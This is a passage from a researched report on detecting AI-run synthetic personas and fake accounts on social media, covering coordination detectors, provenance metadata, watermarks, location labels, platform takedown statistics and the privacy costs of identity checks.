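Here c is the number of matches, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts in the two channels. Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches have a tie of 0.2, while two with 2,000 posts each and 40 matches have a tie of 0.02. Without this adjustment, large news channels covering the same events ranked above the campaigns. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

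The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for an easy campaign and for one that avoids the signal.

| Signal | Two channels match if they | Easy campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Post the same text within an hour | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords) |
| Shared links | Post the same link within an hour | 1.00 (posts carry a link) | Uninformative (no link) |
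| Timing | Share two-minute slots more often than their activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 (all post within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | Use largely the same words within six hours | 0.86–0.93 (reworded stories with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague stories without names) |
| Similar meaning | Post messages with nearly the same meaning within six hours | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague campaign post a day) |

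An LLM can reword a message for every account at almost no cost, which defeats the search for identical text. Operators can just as easily spread out the posts and drop the link.

Comparing posts by meaning works much better. The detector uses a model that converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. The detector found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

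The exception is slow campaigns, where the detector does even worse than its AUC suggests. When each fake channel made one vague campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real ones when there were four campaign posts a day, but 16.6% in the slow campaign where each channel retold the story in its own voice. With ten fake channels and 195 real ones, the 16.6% rate means 8 correct flags and about 32 false ones.

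Even with the 0.3% error rate, only about 21% of the flags would be right if one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign.

The false flags in the slow campaign were also uneven across groups. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, with only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are unreliable. The pattern makes sense, though, because aggregators and state-aligned outlets relay the same sources and so resemble a campaign.

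Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which LLMs ran the ordinary channels too. The meaning detector scored about 0.6 on a kind of campaign it had identified perfectly in the real data, because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones. The researchers warn that channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since one model wrote for every channel, while real people use many models and usually have their own things to say.

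In the simulation, some ordinary channels picked up the fake story and repeated it in their own words. The detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A platform that acted on those flags would punish people the operator had deceived.

These results come from public messages alone, but a platform can also see which devices, internet addresses and phone numbers accounts share, and an operator can't disguise those by rewording posts. An account's history can help too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts now vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities, and it looks instead at how accounts change over time. The Hungarian Pages that posted ordinary news for months and then changed their names all at once would stand out on this measure, however well written their posts were.

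X's August 2026 disclosure of a suspected Chinese network suggests that such private evidence matters. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 accounts, of which about 200 had posted against American AI data centres. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots and found 90 posts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. That is very little text to compare, so X probably relied on other evidence. Outsiders can't easily check a conclusion based on data only X has.

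### X's fight with reply bots

In February 2026 X stopped programs from replying to a post through its API unless the post's author had mentioned or quoted the program's account. PiunikaWeb reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called this closing the front door. By April X was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin Blog's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026).

Automated replies continued anyway. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that in July X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people. Bier objected to their use of AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop", so X didn't have to decide whether any reply was false or harmful.

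In posts collected by Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier said most of these accounts were posting generic commentary about AI to gain followers and then sell paid promotion to AI companies. He said 99.99% of X's spam is economically motivated. That figure covers only the spam X recognises, which is less likely to include a slow political persona.

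The operators adapted quickly. Bier described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or once every four or five days, each time after X blocked the last one. Some operators had started to generate replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, and X blocked that too. Bier said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, whereas the old Twitter would have left such a problem for months. If every method lasted 18 hours, the spammer with 40 methods would have got through about a sixth of the time. That may still be profitable, but it's much less than getting through all the time.

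When a platform blocks a method, the operator also learns what to change. Operators can get around API restrictions by writing a script that controls the ordinary website. X bans this and threatens permanent suspension, but it has to detect the script first. It also wrongly flags some legitimate users. One told Bier that X had labelled their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review.

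X's developer rules allow automated accounts, but each must carry an "Automated" label, say in its profile who operates it, and link to a human-managed account. It may reply only to people who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. X bans automated likes, and developers need its approval before launching AI-written replies.

A newer kind of bot on X, which businesses have to build themselves, serves customers through private messages. Social Media Today gives the example of a coffee bar whose bot takes orders, and says others could handle bookings or service updates. According to X, these accounts have no password or login and act only through a digital token that the owner's software holds. Their label reads "Automated by" followed by the owner's handle, and a developer project gets one bot by default. The token lets the bot read public posts and send private messages but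 not post publicly, so it can't join a political thread.

Only honest operators will use these labels, but the official route still helps X act against synthetic personas, because an automated account that skips it has broken a rule even if all its posts are lawful. X then only has to prove automation, which is easier than proving a false identity. This doesn't help against a persona whose operator pastes in each AI-written post by hand.

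### Signed metadata

Provenance records start from the origin of a file or an account. For images, video and audio, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and people often call its records Content Credentials. They work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator calculates a short code from the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file.
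2. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, together with claims such as the time of creation, the edits and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the claims since the signer made them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene is true. It also doesn't show that the file belongs to whoever posts it. An operator who steals a woman's selfie from another site could copy its valid manifest too.

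The claims in provenance records can also be wrong. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an image can carry a valid manifest asserting human authorship while a watermark in its pixels marks it as AI-made. Both checks succeed because neither uses the other's result. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that programs for checking manifests gave inconsistent results and that compromised certificates could pass.

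In practice, the bigger problem is that manifests disappear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms, and all eight removed them, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

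Indicator, a publication about online deception, has run larger tests of whether platforms label AI images and videos. In its first audit, in October 2025, platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. For its second, in March 2026, it posted more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share labelled as AI, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
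| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

These rates improved everywhere except on Instagram. They measure labelling, so a missing label may mean that the platform received the record but ignored it. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that Meta's AI tool marks its images in a different metadata field from the one OpenAI and Google use, and that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't read that field. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's. Better engineering could fix failures like these.

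Engineering cannot make a deceptive operator keep the provenance record, because a screenshot removes it. Indicator's images came from an auditor who wanted platforms to recognise them, so an operator who tries to hide an image's origin should avoid recognition more often than these rates suggest.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so copying a file without its metadata doesn't remove it. Google's SynthID is the best-known example and works on both text and images. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses the text version in Gemini and that Anthropic has adapted it for Claude. OpenAI offers its own text watermark, textGrain, as an option to API customers and is introducing it in the EU in Codex, its coding tool.

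SynthID marks text by slightly changing how the model chooses words. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next word. A secret key and the preceding words assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 that looks random, and the model keeps a candidate with a 1 if either has one. If the two values are independent, the chosen word has a 1 three quarters of the time. Words written without the key have a 1 about half the time.

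A detector that has the key counts the ones. In 200 words, marked text would have about 150 and other text about 100, a gap that chance almost never produces. A marked 20-word post would have about 15 rather than 10, but about one unmarked post in 50 would have 15 or more by luck. The signal is weaker in real text, since the model often has only one sensible next word. The real system runs many rounds with more candidates, but like other text detectors it works poorly on short posts.

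Dao and colleagues tested how often such detectors wrongly flag unmarked text. The advertised false-positive rate was 1%, but the real rates were often much higher.

A detector's 1% false-positive rate can be an average over all the secret keys a company might choose, while the company uses only one. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company that picks a bad key will wrongly flag 10% of human text for as long as it uses that key. Dao and colleagues found this problem in OpenAI's method, whose average stayed near 1% while some keys did considerably worse. They had to rebuild the detector from OpenAI's technical report, so OpenAI's own version may behave differently.

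The other reason is that a company may set the detector's threshold on one kind of text and then use it on another. When the researchers tried the SynthID detector on Python code, every key they tested exceeded the advertised rate. Social media posts, with their slang and mixed languages, could easily differ from a company's test data.

The opposite error, missing a watermark that is present, is more common once people edit the text. According to *Watermarking* (2026), a detector whose threshold was set on unedited model output misses the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of marked documents from real-world use, compared with about 10% of unedited ones. A watermark is therefore unlikely to expose an operator who has a second model rephrase every post.

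Image watermarks last better than manifests, which are signed provenance records. Guidance from the NSA and Australian and other agencies (NSA, 2025) describes "durable" credentials that combine a manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint of the image. If an upload removes the manifest, a platform can use the watermark to find a stored copy of it.

Platforms and researchers also need access to detectors. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large AI companies in August 2026, just after laws in California and the EU began to require public detection tools. Seven appeared to have none. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

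### Why a missing record proves nothing

If the holiday selfies of a supposed Berlin resident carry an AI watermark, a moderator has good reason to ask for proof that she exists. The watermark doesn't prove that she is fake, because plenty of real people use AI portraits.

A missing provenance record is almost no evidence that an image is fake. IPTC found a C2PA manifest in 15 (0.22%) of the 6,845 images its Metawatch tool had collected by mid-2026, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Even if all 15 were genuine photos and no fake had a manifest, a missing manifest would make an image only about 1.002 times as likely to be fake as before.

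It is even harder to infer the origin of text from a missing provenance record. Typing a comment creates no signed record, and copying and pasting text carries no metadata with it. A comment with neither a signature nor a watermark could come from a person, a model that doesn't watermark its text, or a model that does but whose text somebody rephrased. If a platform treated unmarked text as human, it would reward operators of synthetic personas for using models that don't watermark.

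### Account-origin labels

In November 2025 X began showing where accounts are based, in a panel called "About This Account". Axios (2025) reports that several accounts presenting themselves as Trump-supporting American women turned out to be in Thailand. Another, supposedly an Ivanka Trump fan page, appeared to connect through the Nigerian app store.

The panel exposed some false stories that no content rule would have caught, but it also got some locations wrong. Fortune (2025) found that it placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. Travel can cause such errors, as can virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. Social Media Today reports that Bier said X had estimated some locations with an old, inaccurate method, and that the country of creation was wrong for some older accounts. He promised nearly 99.99% accuracy after an upgrade, which on a site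 with 500 million accounts would still leave about 50,000 with the wrong country.

The label gives evidence about a connection, an app store or a registration, none of which identifies the person. An operator who lives in the target country gets an accurate label and looks more credible because of it. An operator elsewhere can rent a local connection, as the Russian network with local phone numbers did through proxy servers. Like phone checks, the label works best on operators who didn't expect it, and the Thai accounts were already running when X introduced it. Anyone who has set up a persona on X since then could plan for the label.

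### What the platform has to watch

All these methods avoid asking people for their names, but they differ in what the platform must collect.

| Method | What the platform judges | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | How often an account acts | A count for each account, device or address |
| Coordination detection | Whether accounts act together | Posts, timing and often device data for everyone in the comparison |
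| Signed metadata and watermarks | How somebody made a file | The file, and sometimes its creator's details |
| Account-origin labels | Where an account connects from | Location and app-store data |

Rate limits are the least intrusive of the three, because a platform can delete each count when the period ends. Signed metadata can reveal more than people expect. C2PA lets creators remove sensitive details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that companies that implement it could override those protections. A label that shows only a country is harmless to most people, but it could expose an exile who writes under a pseudonym for readers at home.

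Coordination detection needs the most data. A platform can't tell whether 40 accounts are unusually similar unless it knows how similar ordinary accounts are, so it has to monitor everyone to catch a few. The data is less sensitive than what an identity check collects, but the platform collects it continuously instead of once. Schroeder and colleagues want public audits of such detectors.

Personas that post slowly increase the amount of data a platform has to keep to detect them. An account that pushes its message once a day leaves a quarter as much evidence in a week as one that does so four times a day. The platform can collect records for longer, but that gives the campaign more time to work and means storing a longer history of everyone else's activity.

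## What do takedown figures show about whether removal works?

Platforms publish how many fake accounts they remove. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's disinformation code, counts 692 million fake accounts removed or restricted on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59%. Despite that increase, Meta estimates that the remaining fakes rose from about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter to about 5% in the fourth.

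The increase doesn't prove that removal failed, because operators may have created more accounts or Meta may have become better at recognising them. Meta also rounds the percentages to whole numbers, so the real increase could be anything from almost nothing to almost two percentage points.

### What each figure leaves out

"Accounts actioned" is the number of accounts a platform removed or restricted in a period. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and leaves them out of this total. The total does include personal profiles created for a business or a pet. It would fall if Meta blocked accounts at sign-up instead of removing them five minutes later, although users would notice no difference.

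In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn stopped 11.9 million fake accounts at registration and restricted another 4.4 million before any member reported them, according to Make Tech Easier. LinkedIn counted both groups, but Meta's definition would exclude the 11.9 million from the total.

Prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, is the only common measure of the fakes that remain after removal, but somebody has to recognise them to estimate it. Meta's prevalence figures for content come from samples that reviewers label, and in 2025 changes to reviewers' training and workflow raised the measured prevalence of adult nudity. Estimates of fake accounts face the same difficulty, because a reviewer who is convinced by a persona will count it as a real person.

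Facebook's estimate also covers only accounts that are active on a given day. The mostly dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan would largely have been left out while they were inactive. Prevalence also gives every account equal weight, so a persona whose posts reach a million people counts the same as a profile someone made for a pet.

The proactive rate is the share of accounts a platform acted against that it found before any user reported them. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) put it at 99.9% for the fourth quarter of 2025 and said it had been consistently above 99%. That leaves about 1.1 million accounts that users reported first. The rate excludes fakes that nobody found, so it would still be 99.9% if Facebook had another 50 million of them. Users are also unlikely to report a persona that has fooled them, so the most convincing fakes are the least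 likely to lower the rate.

Influence operations are small by comparison. Meta's latest threat report at the time covered six covert networks with a total of about 1,450 Facebook accounts, or one for every 760,000 accounts that Facebook took action against in the last quarter of 2025. If Meta had missed all six networks, it could still have published the same total and the same proactive rate.

The fourth measure, enforcement precision, is the share of removals that were correct. It deals with mistakes against real users, so it belongs with the evidence on wrongful removals below.

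### Why removals can rise while the fakes remain

The number of fake accounts on a platform depends on how many arrive and how long they last:

fakes present = arrivals per day × average days survived

The formula holds when arrivals and survival times are steady. Suppose 10,000 fakes register every day and last two days on average. The platform then has 20,000 fakes at any moment and removes 10,000 a day, because every fake is eventually removed. If operators double their output and fakes still last two days, both figures double, to 40,000 fakes on the platform and 20,000 removals a day.

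Now suppose output stays at 10,000 a day but the platform halves the time a fake lasts. The number of fakes live at any time falls from 20,000 to 10,000, but the platform still removes 10,000 a day. Apart from a brief jump while it clears the backlog, the removal total doesn't show the improvement.

Facebook's figures for 2025 look like this:

| Quarter | Fake accounts actioned | Estimated fake share of users |
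|---|---|---|
| January–March | About 1 billion | 3% |
| April–June | 687 million | 4% |
| July–September | 692 million | 4% |
| October–December | 1.1 billion | 5% |

Meta acted against nearly as many accounts in the first quarter as in the last, but the estimated share of fake accounts was 3% in the first quarter and 5% in the last. Some of that difference may come from how Meta measures, since it now uses daily users as the base and no longer publishes Facebook's monthly figure. The first-quarter total of roughly 1 billion is inferred by subtracting the other three quarters from the full-year total of about 3.5 billion that PPC Land (2026) reports. The shares for the first half of the year come from Social Media Today.

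The longer record is just as hard to interpret. Meta's yearly takedown total was 6.5 billion in 2019 and again in 2021, fell to 2.62 billion in 2023 and rose to 4.33 billion in 2024. PPC Land took these numbers from VAB, a video advertising trade body that competes with Meta for advertisers' money, but VAB copied them from Meta's site. VAB treats them as only a proxy for the scale of the problem.

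### Accounts that last minutes and accounts that last months

An average survival time can combine accounts removed within minutes with accounts that survive much longer. Meta describes three stages of defence. It blocks some registrations outright, for example from internet addresses that create accounts in bulk. It removes other accounts at sign-up, mostly within minutes, because of signs such as a suspicious email address. Then it looks for accounts that got past both stages, often because they showed no sign of being fake at first. A carefully prepared persona is likely to be in this last group.

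Suppose a million fakes arrive every day. The platform catches 99.5% of them in ten minutes, and the rest last 200 days.

| Group | Arrivals and removals per day | Average survival | Present at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fakes | 995,000 | 10 minutes | About 6,900 |
| Long-lived personas | 5,000 | 200 days | 1,000,000 |

The long-lived personas make up half a percent of removals but more than 99% of the fakes that users can encounter. If spammers registered five times as many crude accounts, removals would rise almost fivefold, but the number of fakes present would rise by less than 3%. If operators created twice as many long-lived personas, the number of fakes present would nearly double, and removals would eventually rise by half a percent.

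Most of the fake accounts Facebook removes last only minutes, but a small share probably last for months. If 2 billion people use Facebook daily (a round number for illustration), a 5% fake share would be 100 million accounts. Meta acted against about 12 million a day in the last quarter of 2025, so the average fake lasted a little over eight days. If 95% of the removed accounts lasted minutes, the other 5% must have lasted about five and a half months on average. This estimate is rough because some of the 100 million are harmless pet and business profiles that can go unnoticed for years, and Meta will never find some of the others.

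Takedown figures are also harder to interpret when operators replace the personas they lose. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 live personas and registers a new one whenever the platform disables one. If each lasts ten days, the platform removes 100 a day. If the platform becomes twice as fast, it removes 200 a day, and there are still 1,000 personas. The rise in removals reflects better enforcement, but the benefit is that the operator pays more. At eight cents per phone verification, the average price for Meta, the operator's bill rises from $8 a day to $16. Faster replacement is a greater burden if every new persona also needs weeks of posting before it is useful.

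Meta writes in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and it aims to raise the cost of returning faster than operators can absorb it. A removal total can't measure that, because an operator who returns five times with 100 accounts each time adds 500 to the total.

### Figures from other platforms

TikTok removed 86.3 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026 (B360 Nepal, 2026), 12% more than the 76.9 million reported for the second quarter of 2025 (The Himalayan Times, 2025). LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Social Media Today, which cites the company's EU disclosure. The figures for Reddit and X are operational claims rather than totals for a reporting period.

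| Platform | Period | Published figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | October–December 2025 | 1.1 billion fake accounts actioned | Meta |
| TikTok | January–March 2026 | 86.3 million fake accounts removed | B360 Nepal |
| LinkedIn (EU) | January–June 2026 | 46% more detected inauthentic activity | Social Media Today |
| Reddit | 2026 | 100,000 accounts removed a day | PPC Land |
| X | April 2026 | Up to 208 bots suspended a minute | Roboin Blog |

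These numbers can't be used to rank the platforms. Reddit's rate would come to about 9 million accounts a quarter, but that counts accounts removed for any reason, while TikTok's figure counts accounts it classed as fake. X's rate is a peak, and its July removal of 42,000 chatbot accounts was a single operation. Of the five figures, only Facebook's comes with an estimate of how many fakes remained.

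LinkedIn's 46% is ambiguous in the same way as Reddit's spam count. It could reflect more enforcement, as Social Media Today suggests, and LinkedIn has been working against engagement pods (groups of users who agree to comment on each other's posts) and automated posting services. The number would also rise if LinkedIn did nothing new and the services found more customers.

Totals for a particular harm are more useful, because they count accounts that somebody was using for a purpose. In December, Meta (2026) announced that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion, a form of blackmail with intimate images, in three months. Meta says it also took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East in 2025. That is about 0.3% of the number of fake accounts Facebook acted against that year, though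 the scam-centre figure may include Meta's other apps. These totals also depend on how many new accounts scammers create, so they can't show whether users were less likely to meet a scammer.

### What Meta's 91% precision means

Meta began publishing its enforcement precision with the third quarter of 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines this as "the percentage of correct removals out of all removals" and puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

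The definition covers content, such as posts and comments, but not accounts. By this definition, about one in eleven pieces of content that Meta removed from Facebook, and one in twelve or thirteen from Instagram, broke no rule. Meta prefers to cite its error rate across all content that people produced, of which it wrongly removed less than 0.1%. That rate can be so low even though only 91% of Facebook removals were correct, because Meta removes less than 1% of content in the first place.

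Precision for fake accounts is almost certainly higher than 91%, because accounts that a script registers by the thousand are much easier to judge than a sarcastic comment. At 91%, Meta would have acted against an absurd 99 million legitimate accounts in the last quarter of 2025. But even at 99.9%, it would have acted against 1.1 million.

A single precision figure for accounts could also mislead. In the example with a million removals a day, suppose the platform is right about 99.99% of the accounts it removes within minutes but only 80% of the established ones. It would wrongly remove about 100 new accounts and 1,000 established ones a day, and its overall precision would still be 99.9%. The real people who own those 1,000 established accounts might lose years of messages and contacts. Platforms also have to look for personas among established accounts, where fakes are rare and a detector's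 flags are therefore least reliable, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

Precision can also improve because a platform removes far less content and so makes fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today points out. It adds that the share of bullying and harassment Meta found before users reported it had fallen over the same period. A platform that acted only on its most certain cases could reach nearly 100% precision and leave most violations up. Meta makes a similar trade-off with advertisers, which protects honest businesses but gives dishonest ones more time. PPC Land reports that the company wants 95% certainty before it bans an advertiser, and cites New York Times reporting that an advertiser can collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before losing the account.

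Quarterly averages also hide short periods with more errors. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and could often appeal only to another AI system. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

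Successful appeals are another way to estimate how many removals were mistakes. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, or 4.8%. It probably made more mistakes than that, since many people don't bother to appeal. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists 3,254 posts removed as misinformation in the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025. Their writers appealed 228 of these removals, and LinkedIn granted 110 of the appeals. So it reversed 3.4% of all removals but 48% of those appealed. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate probably lies between the two figures.

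### Voluntary reports and EU reports

Companies decide what goes into a voluntary report and can change it. VAB notes that Meta has not published its number of false and duplicate accounts in its US securities filings since 2023, which leaves its transparency site as the main public source. In 2026, Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports, saying this would match the timetable of EU rules. It plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, which may improve the estimates but will make them harder to compare with older ones.

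The headline findings for the first half of 2026 cover precision and changes in the prevalence of nudity and violent content, but not fake accounts.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report on their moderation in the EU. According to Meta, its DSA reports break down government requests by country and alleged violation, and include reports from users and from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose complaints platforms must handle first. These figures show who asked for removals and why, but not how many fakes the platform missed.

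DSA reports provide better denominators for calculating the share of accounts that are fake. LinkedIn advertises 1.3 billion members worldwide, but its DSA report lists 56.5 million active users in the EU, about 30% of its members there. The choice of denominator can change the fake share threefold. If a site has 1,000 members, 300 of them active, and 10 of the active ones are fake, fakes are 1% of members and 3.3% of active users.

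Companies join the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation voluntarily, but since July 2025 the code has been part of the Digital Services Act framework. In March 2026, signatories published their first reports since that change, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Signatories answer the same questions about a common list of commitments, which makes their answers easier to compare, but they can choose which commitments to sign. Meta reports for Facebook on Commitment 14, which covers fake accounts, bot-driven amplification and purchased engagement. LinkedIn's report doesn't cover Commitment 14, but it does cover the next two, on AI systems and on sharing information about influence operations.

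A common format doesn't guarantee correct numbers. Meta's table of removed advertisements lists more than 2,700 in Estonia that broke its rules on health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or election interference, but gives the total removed there for any reason as "over 700". Germany has the same problem, with over 23,000 in the narrower category and over 21,000 in total. Some of the columns are probably misaligned. Outsiders can spot errors like this in country-level tables, but not in a single worldwide total.

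### Tests from outside

The most direct way to test removal is to create fake accounts or buy fake engagement and record how much remains. The tester knows what is fake, so the result includes what the platform missed.

The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview was an accidental test of this kind. Reddit's filters had hidden 21 of its 34 accounts by the time it ended. If all 34 had run for the full four months and faced the same risk of being hidden each day, an average account would have lasted about 125 days. Some accounts may have started later, and 34 is a small sample. Still, a lifetime of months is much longer than one would guess from 100,000 removals a day, and it is consistent with the example with two groups. Many of the personas would still have been active on the forum in the third month.

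Tests that involve buying have mostly measured something other than removal. The NATO centre documented the continued sale of fake likes and views, which shows that sellers expect to stay in business, but the likes and views they deliver may still disappear a week later. The Cambridge team tried to verify fake Facebook accounts with rented phone numbers, which tested whether the accounts could pass verification but not what happened to them afterward.

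Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is a useful comparison because outsiders could measure its result. From just before the ban took effect in December 2025 to June 2026, Meta removed 756,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it suspected belonged to Australian children, according to Ammon News' *Meta says it has taken down 756,000 Australian teen accounts* (2026). Yet government figures and several independent studies found that more than eight in ten under-16s were still on social media in the first three months of the ban. These findings show that a large removal total reveals little about how many people remain. They don't show that Meta's removals were useless, because they cover all platforms and Meta removed many of the accounts after those three months. Researchers can't run a similar survey of synthetic personas, because the operators wouldn't answer honestly.

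Researchers can instead measure what users are likely to see. Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, has done this twice for misinformation on major platforms in Europe, with similar results each time. Its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that X accounts that repeatedly share misleading content were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility accounts. Most other platforms showed no significant difference. These results don't directly measure fake accounts, since real people also share many falsehoods, but the method doesn't depend on a platform's own count of its successes. It could also be used for synthetic personas if reviewers could recognise them.

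Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a rising trend of videos that impersonate real doctors or feature fictitious AI-generated ones. A fictitious doctor is a synthetic persona in the full sense if the account presents the doctor as a real person. Health topics account for 61% of the AI-generated misinformation that the report measured on YouTube and 57% on TikTok, but these shares don't show how many fictitious doctors there are or how quickly platforms remove them.

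### No separate count of AI personas

Platforms' totals for fake accounts don't separate AI-run personas from other fakes. TikTok's closest figure is that 2.1% of the videos it removed in early 2026 were edited media or AI-generated content, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026). That category includes misleading edits by real people and leaves out AI personas that post only text. Meta's threat reports describe how individual networks used AI, but Meta chooses which cases to publish, so the reports can't show what share of fake accounts use it.

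Early removal makes it difficult to count fake accounts by intended use. Meta acknowledges in *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026) that it can't always know what each fake account would have been used for. An account that lasts four minutes has no posts, invented biography or conversations to show whether it would have posed as a trauma counsellor or sold fake handbags. A platform could classify the accounts that survive longer, which are a small part of the total but matter most.

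Takedown figures don't isolate the effect of verification either. When Reddit and X announced their checks on suspicious accounts, neither had results to publish. Comparing total removals before and after the checks would not show whether they worked, because a successful check might raise removals, as more suspects fail it, or lower them, as operators stop trying. X also changed its rules on automated replies in the same year, and Reddit introduced new spam filters. Either company could isolate the effect of its check by sending it to a random half of the accounts it suspects and comparing how many fakes remain active in each half a few months later.

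## What does verification cost in privacy and access, and what did real-name laws achieve?

Nobody yet knows how many synthetic personas identity checks stop, but some of the harms to real users are easier to measure. A company that stores passport photos can leak them. Anyone with access to records that tie accounts to legal names can look up who wrote what. People without the right document or phone can't use the service, and people who need anonymity may say less or leave. Most of the evidence about anonymity comes from South Korea and China, which have both imposed identity checks nationwide.

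### Documents that leak

In September 2025 the chat platform Discord discovered that an intruder had used a contractor's device to get into its customer service system, according to its *Notice of Data Incident* (2025). Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says government ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked. The intruder could also see names, email addresses and messages to support staff. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. Discord considers the hackers' figures inflated, and its support contractor, 5CA, denies that anyone broke into its systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025).

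Support staff had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages. An automated check can delete a document quickly, as Persona promised to do within seven days for Reddit's British users. An appeal puts the same document in front of a person, often in a system that keeps its records for much longer. The size of a possible leak depends on both the number of checks and the storage time:

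records exposed = checks per day × days stored

Suppose a platform checks 5,000 people a day and deletes each ID photo after seven days, so it holds 35,000 photos at a time. If 2% of those people appeal and the support team keeps their photos for a year, the support archive holds 36,500. A deletion promise that covers only the automated check would then leave out about half of the photos at risk of theft.

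Meta's promise to delete its numerical descriptions of faces has a similar limit. Meta reserves the right to recreate the descriptions from the selfie or ID photo to check that its system works, which would require keeping the picture for some time. In February, Fortune (2026) also reported renewed scrutiny of how an outside vendor handled Discord users' information.

A victim can replace a stolen document, but not the face or date of birth on it. Operators of synthetic personas can try to reuse stolen documents, so a leak at one platform may weaken the checks at others.

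### People who can't pass

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. That is down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017. Many of them are children whose births were never registered, so the number who would use social media is smaller.

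Far more people have an identity document but no convenient way to use it online. UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* reports that 2.9 billion people lack a digital ID for remote transactions, and that women, rural communities and people with less education are the most affected. If that figure includes everyone without official ID, the other 2.1 billion have some proof of identity, but not a digital one. Some of them could still photograph a passport or identity card if they had a suitable phone and the site accepted their country's documents.

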